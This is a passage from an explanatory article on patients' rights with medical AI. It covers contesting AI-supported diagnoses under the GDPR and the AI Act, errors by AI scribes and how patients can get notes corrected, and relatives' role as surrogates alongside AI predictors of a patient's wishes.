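The best-known results predate the pilot and come from Doctronic's comparison of its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI and the doctors agreed on the most likely diagnosis in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%. This is encouraging, but agreement does not prove that either was right. Urgent-care visits are also quite different from renewals, where the main danger is that a drug that used to suit the patient no longer does.

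The 250 reviews can detect common problems but not rare ones. Even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (a standard statistical estimate, three divided by the number of cases), or 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. Continuing to check a random sample would narrow this uncertainty.

Once the AI acts alone, the patient may be the only human present when it makes the decision. A pharmacist still dispenses the medicine and may notice a dangerous combination, but usually knows much less than the patient about how the patient has been feeling. Imagine a man renewing his prescription for blood pressure tablets who has felt dizzy since his doctor raised the dose. He puts the dizziness down to age, so when the AI asks about side effects, he says he has none. He also wants the renewal, which gives him a reason not to mention anything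 that could delay it. A doctor seeing him in person might notice him steady himself on the desk.

A patient who distrusts the AI can ask a doctor to renew the prescription instead. This is easy for patients who can get an appointment, but those who can't may have to choose between the AI and running out of tablets. Their lack of access to a doctor is the best argument for the pilot, because missing doses can also be dangerous. As Yu argues, a right to refuse is meaningful only if the patient has a clinically reasonable alternative. For automated renewals, that alternative could be a doctor patients can reach through the same service before their medicine runs out.

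### Why refusal leaves a faulty system running

Even when refusal works perfectly for one patient, it does not correct the software. Ploug and Holm explain that an AI model that does not change after release will always produce the same output from the same data. If it gives one patient a wrong diagnosis, it will make the same mistake with the next patient with the same data.

Refusal can make a faulty system look more accurate. Suppose that software assesses 1,000 patients, 200 of whom belong to a group that was poorly represented in its training data. It makes errors for 15% of that group and 5% of everyone else, so it gets 70 cases wrong, an error rate of 7%. If half of the group distrusts the software and refuses it, it makes 55 errors in 900 cases, and its error rate falls to 6.1%. The rate falls only because the software assesses fewer of the patients for whom it works badly.

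Hospitals can limit this problem by treating refusals as information about the system. Temsah and colleagues recommend that clinicians record why a patient declined and what they agreed on instead. The hospital would also need to compare refusals across groups and give the results to someone who can investigate or suspend the software. If many patients from one group refuse the software, the hospital should test how well it works for that group, including on stored scans or records from patients who have agreed to this use. Otherwise, patients who refuse may avoid an error that the hospital keeps making with everyone else.

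## The right to an explanation and to contest a decision

A patient who contests an AI-supported diagnosis makes someone review it. If the challenge exposes a fault, the hospital can correct it for other patients too. Refusing the AI seldom leads to such a correction. But patients first need information about the result, as Kathryn needed before she could dispute her overdose score.

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that being able to say "I disagree" is worthless on its own. In their view, an explanation is good enough when it lets the patient challenge the diagnosis effectively. They list 13 pieces of information, in four groups, that patients should be able to get:

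- Data: what types of personal data the software used, and where they came from.
- Bias: what data the developer trained the software on, who labelled them, and what tests for bias it went through.
- Performance: how accurate the software is, how testers measured this, which inputs mattered most, what the alternative diagnoses are, and what would lead staff to reconsider.
- Division of labour: what the AI did, what health professionals did, and who is legally responsible.

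The two philosophers later added four formal conditions for a right to contest. It must rest on moral values, protect patients effectively, be proportionate to the burdens it places on others, and belong to a more general right to contest medical decisions. Under the last condition, patients could also contest decisions a doctor made without AI, though requests for training data would not apply.

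Hospitals would have to tell every patient when AI had contributed advice, but would give the other information only on request. Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. Developers and hospitals would still need all 13 answers available, and hospitals would have to train staff to explain them.

### Contesting one diagnosis

Samuel is a fictional 58-year-old Black man with a dark patch on the sole of his foot. A nurse photographs it, and software rates it as probably harmless. A dermatologist looks at the photo and the rating, then signs a diagnosis of a benign mole. Samuel thinks the patch is growing, so he contests the diagnosis. The table shows how his challenge might proceed.

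| | What Samuel asks | Who answers, and what they tell him | What staff must reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What did the software use, and where did it come from? | The clinic: the photo, and a note in his record that the patch is ten years old. He had said ten months. | The clinic corrects the note and runs the software again. |
| Bias | Whose skin did the developer train it on, and how did anyone test it for bias? | The developer, through the clinic: mostly pale skin, with tests for bias by age and sex only. | The dermatologist decides how far to rely on the rating for Samuel. |
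| Performance | How often does it miss cancer? What else could the patch be, and what would change the diagnosis? | The clinic: it finds 95% of melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) overall, but only 70% on darker skin in a later study. The main alternative is melanoma, and growth would be a reason to look again. | Samuel has already reported growth, so a doctor examines the foot. |
| Division of labour | Who made the diagnosis, and who is responsible for it? | The dermatologist: she signed it and is responsible, but she saw the rating first and never saw the foot. | A second dermatologist examines Samuel without seeing the rating. |

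The accuracy figure for darker skin matters a great deal. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patches like Samuel's are melanomas, and that the software correctly clears 810 of the 900 harmless ones. If it misses 5 melanomas, a patient with a reassuring result has a 0.6% chance of having melanoma. If it misses 30, the chance is 3.6%. A dermatologist who knew only the overall figure would be much too confident about Samuel's result.

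Samuel's challenge takes some of two doctors' time, which seems proportionate to the risk of missing a melanoma. Demanding a new trial of the software before he accepts any result would be disproportionate, although the clinic may have good reason to run one for its patients as a group.

Even with all this information, Samuel needs someone to consider his challenge. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submissions differed on what contesting a decision involves, but they described the same processes people use to challenge human decisions. Lyons and colleagues argue that, as well as an explanation, people need a way to raise a challenge and a process for reviewing it. They cite a survey in which many social media users who appealed against moderation decisions had difficulties,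 such as finding no instructions or getting no reply. A hospital could easily fail patients in the same way unless its rules name a reviewer and set a deadline.

### The GDPR and two rulings on credit scores

EU data protection law already gives people a right to contest decisions, but only some decisions. When a solely automated decision is lawful under Article 22 of the GDPR because the person consented to it, they must still be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

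These protections may come too late for patients. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* points out that the human may step in only at the end, for example after an AI-controlled insulin pump has delivered the wrong dose. Nobody has to act on the patient's view, and an organisation might even decide the patient's challenge automatically.

Patients whose doctors sign off on AI outputs may also have trouble claiming these protections. The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling on credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) could help them. In that case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it disclosed her score and outlined how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

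The Court counted the score itself as an automated decision because a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it would not have made a decision, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Patients can face the same problem, because the hospital makes the diagnosis but the developer knows how the software works. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner said that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do preparatory work for decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

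Under the SCHUFA ruling, it matters how heavily a doctor who signs a diagnosis relies on the software. The case for applying Article 22 is strongest where software classifies most images itself and shows doctors only the borderline ones, because no doctor examines the rest. It is much weaker where clinicians often depart from the software's advice, as they did in the Kenyan trial. Samuel's case falls between these. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on a German court's description of how strongly lenders drew on the scores. Samuel would need similar evidence about his clinic, and would still have to show that the dermatologist's review did not count as real human involvement. The Court did not have to decide how much review is enough, because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated.

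A 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union deals with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Customers can ask for the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, according to the Court in a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that considers some of this information a trade secret must tell an authority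 or court, which weighs the competing interests.

Under this ruling, the clinic might have to tell Samuel that the software would have rated the patch as suspicious if his record had said ten months. This would be much more useful to him than a list of weights. But he is entitled to this explanation only if his diagnosis counts as an automated decision. Otherwise, he can still use ordinary GDPR access rights to see the data the clinic holds about him and ask where they came from. Those rights cover the first of Ploug and Holm's four groups but leave out most of the rest.

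### When a doctor's review removes the right

In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026), Ankolekar writes that human oversight is meant to protect patients but may weaken their legal claim to an explanation, because the decision may no longer count as purely automated.

Suppose one clinic sends patients the software's results directly, while another has a doctor approve each result after a ten-second glance. Patients at the second clinic may be hardly any safer, but they could lose their rights under Article 22. A hospital could even add a cursory review to keep the article from applying.

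*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* discusses several ways to interpret the law that would reduce this problem. European data protection authorities say that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which requires a person with the competence and authority to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, argued that a decision formally made by a person can still count as automated if the software's output has a decisive influence. The paper itself proposes reading Article 22 in light of patients' existing rights, such as informed consent. This reading would allow automated medical decisions, subject to conditions and safeguards.

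The authorities' test is necessary but too easy to pass, since the doctors who accepted planted errors in experiments were competent and free to disagree. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that review is cursory, because careful doctors would nearly always agree with very accurate software. It would be more informative to measure whether doctors record their own view before they see the output, how long they spend reviewing it, and how often they overrule outputs that later prove wrong. Because hospitals can collect this evidence and patients cannot, it would be fair to make the hospital show that its review is meaningful.

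A simpler solution is to give patients the right whenever AI contributes substantially to a decision, regardless of who signs it. Ploug and Holm propose this, and the EU's AI Act does it for a short list of uses.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act covers

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of" an AI output, so patients can still claim an explanation when a doctor has signed the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital, not the developer, has to provide the explanation.

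Accounts of Article 86 disagree about whether it covers medical devices. Ankolekar describes the right as applying to high-risk AI in general, which would include many devices. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* says that the article explicitly excludes medical devices. The text does not quite support either account, because it limits the right to uses listed in Annex III and never mentions medical devices. Most devices fall outside the article because they are not on that list, but a device that is listed, such as software for emergency triage, appears to be covered.

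| Clinical system | Does Article 86 apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage software | Yes | On the list, even if it is also a medical device |
| Software that prioritises emergency calls | Yes | On the list |
| Software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services | Yes | On the list |
| Software that reads mammograms or photos of skin | No | High-risk only as a medical device |
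| Early warning score on a hospital ward | Probably not | Monitors inpatients and does not sort emergency arrivals |
| Software that sorts routine referrals | Probably not | Not emergency triage |
| AI scribe | No | Not on the list |

Article 86 also does not require the hospital to reconsider its decision. If triage software puts a patient at the back of an emergency queue, the patient could find out why, but probably only after the wait is over.

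Article 86 does not help Samuel, and Article 22 probably doesn't either. His best claim is under national medical law, which generally requires doctors to tell patients about their diagnosis and the alternatives, and to let them see their file. These duties apply no matter how much of the decision was automated, although they were not written for AI.

### Explanations that mislead

Even a doctor who wants to explain an AI output may be unable to. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer and shows a heat map of the areas that influenced the result. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist realises that the output doesn't include a reason.

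In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) explain that a complete account of the software's calculations would be accurate but nobody could interpret it, so explanation methods have to simplify. One method, called LIME, makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, the heat map, shows which part of an image affected the output but not which feature in that part did. The doctor then simplifies the explanation again for the patient. Ankolekar warns that the result can sound plausible without matching how the software works.

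Some researchers would therefore rely less on explanations. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues, 2026) points out that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, and suggests judging opaque AI by whether doctors can justify using it, given its results and the patient's values. Gerdes (2025) worries that putting accuracy first could lead to "double paternalism", in which doctors follow advice they don't understand and patients then follow the doctors. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues acknowledge that explanations also help people to contest decisions and analyse errors.

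The objection is a good reason not to rely on heat maps, but it only slightly weakens the case for a right to contest. Among Ploug and Holm's 13 items, the main one that depends on the software's inner workings is which inputs mattered most. Most of the others are facts that people can record and check, such as who tested the software and on whom. A heat map centred on Samuel's patch would have been accurate and perhaps reassuring, but it would not have revealed the wrong date or the lack of darker skin in the training data.

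Ploug and Holm also advise doctors to find out why a patient is asking. Someone about to agree to major surgery may want to know how certain the diagnosis is. Someone who expected a different diagnosis needs to know why the doctor ruled it out, which current explanation methods often cannot show. A patient who suspects a mistake may need a way to contest the result more than an explanation of it. An explanation can prompt a challenge, for instance if a patient learns that the software gives weight to a test they never had.

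Ankolekar suggests that a useful explanation would cover what the AI recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its known limitations, and the alternatives. Hospitals could test their explanations by asking patients about these points afterwards. This is a better test than checking that patients were given a document, since between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding or using health information.

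### Second opinions from doctors and from other AI

A patient who still doubts a diagnosis after an explanation can ask for a second opinion. Ploug and Holm define this as an independent assessment that the treating team's views have not influenced. They would require the health system to arrange one for AI-supported diagnoses, though it would not have to come from a doctor. The original software cannot provide the second opinion, because it would normally repeat its answer.

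Another doctor can examine the patient, ask new questions and notice that a record is wrong. Doctors can also give their reasons, which the patient can then question. But doctors cost more than software and may defer to the AI's answer if they see it first.

A different AI system can give a second opinion quickly and cheaply, and may detect something in a scan that both the doctor and the original software missed. This could make second opinions possible in emergencies, when there is rarely time to find another doctor and when, as Ploug and Holm note, time pressure makes automation bias more likely. But if both systems use the same incorrect record, they may make the same mistake.

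The value of a second AI opinion also depends on whether the two systems tend to make the same errors. Suppose one AI misses 100 of 1,000 cancers and another is equally accurate overall. If their errors are unrelated, the second will find 90 of the 100 that the first missed. If the developers trained both on similar images, it might find only 30. Ploug and Holm say that researchers still need to work out what makes two systems independent enough. At a minimum, the second system should not receive the first one's answer or the doctor's, because it might repeat what it is given, as in Everett and colleagues' trial.

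BMJ's *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) argues that if a colleague's mistaken second opinion changes a doctor's mind, the doctor is not solely to blame. Responsibility is harder to share with software. One proposal, the "rule of disagreement", would let doctors use AI as a second opinion but have them consult another human when they and the AI disagree.

Ploug and Holm would let patients choose between a doctor and an AI for now, though they think health systems may eventually offer only the AI. Patients will need advice on this choice, because the better option depends on the likely source of error. An independent AI could be very useful for a mammogram, since most of the relevant evidence is in the image. Samuel needs a doctor, because the software had the wrong date and nobody has examined his foot. If the second dermatologist disagrees with the first,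 a biopsy could show who is right.

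## Patients checking AI-written medical records

The software that misjudged Samuel's foot relied on a note that had "ten years" where he had said "ten months". A patient who reads a note soon after the visit may catch a mistake like this before anyone acts on it. Patients have another reason to check notes written by AI scribes, which can introduce errors that the doctor never made and may not notice.

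### How a wrong note becomes a wrong decision

A scribe can get a word wrong, leave something out or fill a gap in the conversation with an invented detail. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found all of these errors. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe wrote that the patient was allergic to aspirin.

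If the doctor signs this note without noticing the error and the patient has a heart attack a year later, the emergency doctor may see the allergy and withhold aspirin, a standard early treatment. Prescribing software that uses the same record may also warn against aspirin. Because the emergency doctor and the software both rely on the same invented sentence, they can seem to confirm each other when neither has independent evidence of an allergy.

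An error can also keep a patient from getting care. In another consultation, the doctor still had to arrange an ECG, a test of the heart's electrical activity, but the note listed it as done. A colleague who read that note would have no reason to arrange one. Ruth's draft note lists a blood thinner that she stopped taking in the spring. If her surgeon signs the note, ward staff may restart the drug after her operation, and she could bleed.

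An accurate note can still cause problems by leaving out information. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which draws on clinicians' online discussions, describes an AI-written discharge summary that listed a patient's new medicines, including an anticonvulsant, but not the reasons for them. The next doctor could not tell whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the anticonvulsant.

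The main safeguard is the doctor's review before signing. In a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI drafts unedited, though some may have needed no changes (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 2026). As with AI advice, omissions may be the hardest errors to catch. Biro, Handley and colleagues point out that a doctor has to remember the conversation to notice them, perhaps after seeing several other patients (*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, 2025).

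### How often AI scribes make errors

| | Biro and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues | Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts | 44, from scripted visits | 356, from real visits | 565, mostly from role-played visits |
| Who judged them | Trainee doctors | The treating doctors | AI models, with doctors checking samples |
| Drafts with an error | 70% | 32% | 31% |
| Omissions | 69% of errors | In 18% of drafts | 23% of errors |
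| Additions or inventions | 8% of errors | In 11.5% of drafts | 29% of errors |
| Wrong or misattributed details | 8% of errors | In 9.3% of drafts | 33% of errors |

The studies disagree partly because they used different standards. Fox and colleagues had an AI model review the same possible errors twice. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any that it could reasonably defend, and 79.0% when given a more lenient instruction. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes they sampled contained an error. A hospital therefore can't compare two products by their published error rates unless the same reviewers judged both in the same way.

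In the UC Davis pilot, doctors judged that 5.3% of AI-written drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day would get one or two such drafts daily.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes tests of 20 AI scribes the province had approved. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one of two simulated consultations. The province did not require the scribes to make doctors confirm they had checked each note. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that two recordings are a very small test and that the results cover tools in use up to summer 2025.

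Human-written notes also contain errors. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a US Veterans Health Administration study in which 18 clinicians and 11 AI scribes wrote notes from recordings of five visits. The human notes scored higher for quality in every case. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a smaller comparison of 18 pairs of notes, scored the AI notes slightly higher overall but slightly lower for accuracy.

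Most of these results are about drafts, but patients read the version their doctor has signed. A clinical informatics specialist told The Hospitalist that nobody had yet studied AI notes after clinicians edited them. It is therefore unclear how many of the errors reach patients' records.

### What patients find

The best evidence that patients can find errors predates AI scribes. In 2017, three US health systems surveyed patients who could read their notes online. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 22,889 patients who had read at least one note. Of these, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, not counting typing errors, and 42.3% of that group called it serious. One patient noticed that a pathology summary listed two cancerous lymph nodes while the full report listed three. The doctor had read only the summary, and the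 patient's correction changed the treatment.

The researchers did not check the patients' reports against the records. Only 21.7% of the invited patients responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more willing to respond. The survey asked whether patients had ever found a mistake in any note, so its 21.1% figure is not comparable with the error rates per note for AI scribes.

*A patient feedback reporting tool for OpenNotes* (Bell, Gerard and Fossa, 2016) describes a smaller study that did check what patients reported. Patients of 41 doctors could comment on their notes through an online form. According to OpenNotes, the group behind the research, clinicians judged 64% of the possible safety concerns patients raised to be definite or possible safety concerns, and 57% of cases led to a change in the record or in care. The 64% is a far better hit rate than the 2 in 30 in the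 earlier invented example of a second check, although some of the "possible" concerns may not have been errors. None of the doctors said the form made their work harder. But only 44% of patients read their notes, and only one in 12 of those used the form.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many errors patients catch in AI-written notes. One large survey, *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, found that most patients considered the scribe helpful, but it included no question about the accuracy of the notes.

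The kinds of errors that AI scribes make suggest that patients could catch many of them. Fox and colleagues found 618 errors, counting repeats, and the table shows five of the six largest groups. The scribes in their study had no access to patients' records, which probably made invented names and sexes more common than they would be in a clinic.

| Error | Number | Example | Could the patient notice? | What could settle a dispute |
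|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong allergies and medicines | 111 | The note gives half the prescribed dose of paracetamol | Often, if they know their medicines | The prescription or the recording |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A man called John Smith becomes a woman | Yes | Identity documents |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | The note gives advice for gastroenteritis but never mentions it | If they remember the doctor saying it | The recording |
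| Examination that never happened | 42 | The note reports examination findings after a phone call | Yes | The appointment log |
| Planned test listed as done | 32 | The ECG | Yes | The lack of a test result |

Patients also misremember around half of what clinicians tell them during visits, according to *Open AI meets open notes*. They are probably more reliable about what they said themselves, which medicines they take and whether anyone examined them than about the details of a treatment plan.

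### Getting a note corrected

Since April 2021, US federal rules have required providers to offer patients rapid online access to their notes, with few exceptions, according to *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*. Suppose that Ruth's hospital is in the US and that she finds the blood thinner in the signed note. She should call the surgeon's office first, because some of the patients in Bell and colleagues' survey got mistakes corrected quickly by telling the clinician. If that fails, the US health privacy law, HIPAA, sets out a formal process:

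1. Ruth asks the hospital to amend the note. The hospital can require a written request with a reason.
2. The hospital has 60 days to act, and can extend this once by 30 days.
3. If it agrees, it must amend the record and make reasonable efforts to tell others who might rely on the error, such as her family doctor.
4. It can decline if it considers the record accurate and complete, or usually if another organisation created it. It must give its reasons in writing.
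5. Ruth can then submit a statement of disagreement. The hospital can add a rebuttal, but it must link her statement to the disputed entry and include the statement, or an accurate summary, whenever it shares that entry.

The right to decline requested changes to a record protects honest clinical judgements. A Swedish patient objected to a note that described them as indecisive and unrealistic about how they felt. A doctor should not have to delete such an assessment just because the patient dislikes it, and a statement of disagreement lets later readers see both views.

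A statement is much less useful when the record contains a factual error. If the hospital leaves the blood thinner on Ruth's medication list, software that estimates her risk of bleeding will probably still count it, because it often uses the list but not the attached letter. Sixty days is also too long to wait when the operation is next week. Hospitals could mark a disputed medicine or allergy as unconfirmed on the list itself while they investigate, so that staff ask the patient before relying on it.

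In the EU, the GDPR gives patients a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. The hospital normally has a month to respond, and it must tell others who received the data about any correction unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

From 2015 to 2021, patients in Sweden's Uppsala region could attach comments to their notes for staff to see. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* (Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund, 2026) analysed 1,655 comments, of which 590 reported errors, missing information or disagreement. One patient pointed out that the problem was in the left foot, not the right. More than half of the comments were unrelated to the content of the note, such as requests for medication or complaints about care. A small symbol was the only sign to staff that a comment existed, and they had no legal duty to read or answer it. The function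 disappeared when the technology behind the national patient portal changed.

A legal right also does little for patients who never use it. In a Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, about four in ten patients who found an error or omission did nothing. Some US patients who did complain got no reply, and one said it took months to correct information about whether they could have surgery. Every note could have a button for reporting errors, with a named person who must answer within a few days if the error could affect treatment.

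### Why deleting the recording matters

If Ruth says she told her surgeon that she had stopped the drug, and the surgeon doesn't remember this, the recording could show whether she said it. But most AI scribe services will already have deleted it, according to the patient's account in New Atlas.

Keeping only the transcript does not solve this problem. If the scribe transcribes "ten months" as "ten years", the transcript and the note will both be wrong, and their agreement will make the error look correct. Without the audio, the hospital has to weigh the patient's memory against a signed note and the memory of a doctor who may have seen hundreds of patients since. HIPAA lets the hospital decline a request to amend the note if it considers the note accurate, so it will often refuse the patient's correction.

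Recordings may matter most for patients who need an interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that, in simulated visits, two scribes copied 80% and 100% of the interpreter's mistranslations of the patient's speech into their notes. A recording contains the patient's original words, so another interpreter could find the errors. These patients may be less likely to notice such errors themselves. In Bell and colleagues' survey, people who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely than English speakers to report a serious mistake.

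A recording can't settle some questions, such as whether an examination was thorough. Keeping it also creates a privacy risk, since it may include things that neither the patient nor the doctor wanted in the record. At an Ontario hospital in 2024, an unapproved transcription tool automatically sent notes of a meeting about patients to current and former staff.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep the audio securely for 30 days after the patient can read the note, and longer if the patient disputes it. Patients who want more privacy could ask for earlier deletion. Without waiting for complaints, hospitals could also check a random sample of notes against the recordings, as Fox and colleagues did with transcripts.

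### Checking records with a chatbot

Many patients can already get help from chatbots with reading their records. In a January 2025 survey, 52% of US adults said they used chatbots or other language models, and 39% of those users had looked for health information with them (Woods, Greene and colleagues, 2025, *From E-Patients to AI Patients*). *Patients and Caregivers Leveraging AI to Improve Their Health Care Journey* describes someone who asked both ChatGPT and Claude about the same MRI results to see whether their answers matched.

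Chatbots can make technical documents easier to understand. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* reports a randomised study of 61 patients, who found AI summaries of MRI reports much easier to read than the originals. Such summaries could help patients notice errors, such as a report about the wrong knee, but the study did not test this.

No published study seems to have measured how many errors patients' chatbots catch in medical records, or how many false alarms they raise, but research on AI checkers gives some indication. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. At that rate, the checker would disagree with clinicians on roughly two statements in a summary of 30. A chatbot with both pathology documents in Bell and colleagues'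 example could probably have found the third lymph node. But a chatbot that has only the note can't detect that the ECG was never done unless the patient mentions it.

False alarms could be a serious problem. When Fox and colleagues told an AI model to look for every kind of error, it flagged about 24 possible errors per note, including repeats. About one per note remained after their strict review. Doctors who examined 13 of the more important rejected suggestions thought all 13 were real errors, so the rejected suggestions were not all false alarms. But the model had the transcript of each visit, which patients rarely have, so a patient's chatbot might well do worse.

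Suppose a scribe saves a doctor three minutes per patient, or 90 minutes over a day of 30 patients. If six of those patients each send a chatbot's list of ten possible errors, and each item takes a minute to answer, the doctor spends an hour replying, which is two-thirds of the time saved. If each of the six first discards the items they know to be wrong or trivial and sends only the most important one, the replies take six minutes.

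Patients also give up some privacy when they paste a record into a chatbot. HIPAA generally doesn't apply to a consumer chatbot company that has no arrangement with the patient's hospital or insurer. Patients can reduce the risk by removing their name, date of birth and record number first.

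## Relatives as decision makers and as a trigger for urgent review

A sedated or confused patient cannot check a note or contest a diagnosis, so a relative may have to act instead. Relatives can have formal authority to decide about treatment as surrogates, which requires them to know what the patient would want. In some health systems they also have the power to call for an urgent review, and to do this they only need to notice that the patient is getting worse.

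### Deciding for a patient who cannot

In most US states, a surrogate must choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Written instructions from the patient generally take priority. If nobody can tell what the patient would have wanted, the surrogate must choose what is best for the patient. Patients can name a surrogate in advance. If they haven't, state law usually ranks the candidates, starting with the spouse and then adult children.

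Relatives in England have less power than many of them expect, because being next of kin does not give them authority over an adult's treatment under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. If Ruth's hospital were in England, Miriam could decide for her only if Ruth had given her a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, or if a court had appointed her. Otherwise the doctor would decide in Ruth's best interests, after considering Ruth's known wishes and consulting Miriam where practicable.

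Surrogates can question or decline an AI-supported recommendation much as patients can, but they have to decide as the patient would. For example, a son who dislikes AI should not turn down an AI-read scan for his mother if she never minded such scans.

Surrogates often misjudge what patients want. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would accept in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than others. In a 2001 trial with 401 older outpatients, Ditto and colleagues found that writing an advance directive did not make surrogates' predictions significantly more accurate, even when the patient and surrogate discussed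 it.

### Predicting a patient's wishes with AI

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want, then use the answers to estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would choose. The predictor is also meant to relieve the surrogates who decide for these patients. In an earlier review of 40 studies, they had found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from making such decisions, sometimes for years.

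In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude rule which assumed that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule predicted about 78% of patients' answers correctly, about the same as surrogates did.

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version, a language model trained on material specific to the patient, such as past treatment decisions and, where available, their own writing. They argue that its predictions would reflect the patient's own reasons and not just those of similar people.

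In a 2024 test, Nolan, Balch and colleagues gave language models 50 simulated cases of incapacitated patients, with descriptions of each patient's values. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility, but only 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. Because the patients were invented, nobody could check the recommendations against what a real person wanted. A more informative test would have real patients record their wishes, then compare how well the AI and the patients' own relatives predict them.

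### When the relative and the prediction disagree

Rid and Wendler would include the prediction of the patient's choice in the discussion between the surrogate and the doctors. In *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence: Why AI Trumps Family* (2020), Hubbard and Greenblum instead argue that the AI should have sole authority if the patient has not appointed a surrogate, because it will probably predict the patient's choice better than relatives and avoid their biases.

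The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared such predictions in 2018 to "naked" statistical evidence in a trial, which shows how a group tends to behave but nothing about the defendant. A personal model partly answers this objection, but it does not help with patients who care more about who decides than about accuracy. If a patient would rather have a daughter decide, even if she sometimes gets it wrong, relying on the software instead would override that wish, even if the software were right about the treatment.

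Greater accuracy would also be a poor reason to let an AI overrule relatives automatically. Suppose relatives judge the patient's wishes correctly in 68 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, the AI does so in 75, and their errors are unrelated. They agree in 59 cases and are right in 51 of those, or 86%. In the 41 cases where they disagree, the AI is right in 24 and the relatives in 17. Always following the AI would go against the patient's wishes in about four in ten disagreements.

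The disagreement is more useful as a prompt to look for evidence. Miriam may know that Ruth changed her mind after a friend's long illness, or may realise that she has been describing what she herself would want. The surrogate should answer before seeing the prediction, to limit automation bias. The surrogate also needs to know what material the AI used, especially if the hospital runs the software and would save money when patients decline treatment.

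### Parents and children

Parents normally decide for young children, and they have to consider the child's interests. A preference predictor would be of little use, because a four-year-old has no settled view of chemotherapy. In England, children under 16 can consent to a treatment if they understand it well enough, and 16- and 17-year-olds can generally consent for themselves. A personal model might draw on years of a teenager's messages, but the teenager's views may be changing quickly.

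Parents have less authority over a child's care than adults have over their own. If parents refuse life-saving treatment for their child, the hospital can ask a court to decide. Courts can also side with doctors when parents want more treatment, as English courts did in the 2017 case of the baby Charlie Gard. If a hospital relies on an AI system's survival estimate in such a dispute, the parents should be able to find out how many children of their child's age the developer tested the system on.

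### Martha's Rule and Ryan's Rule

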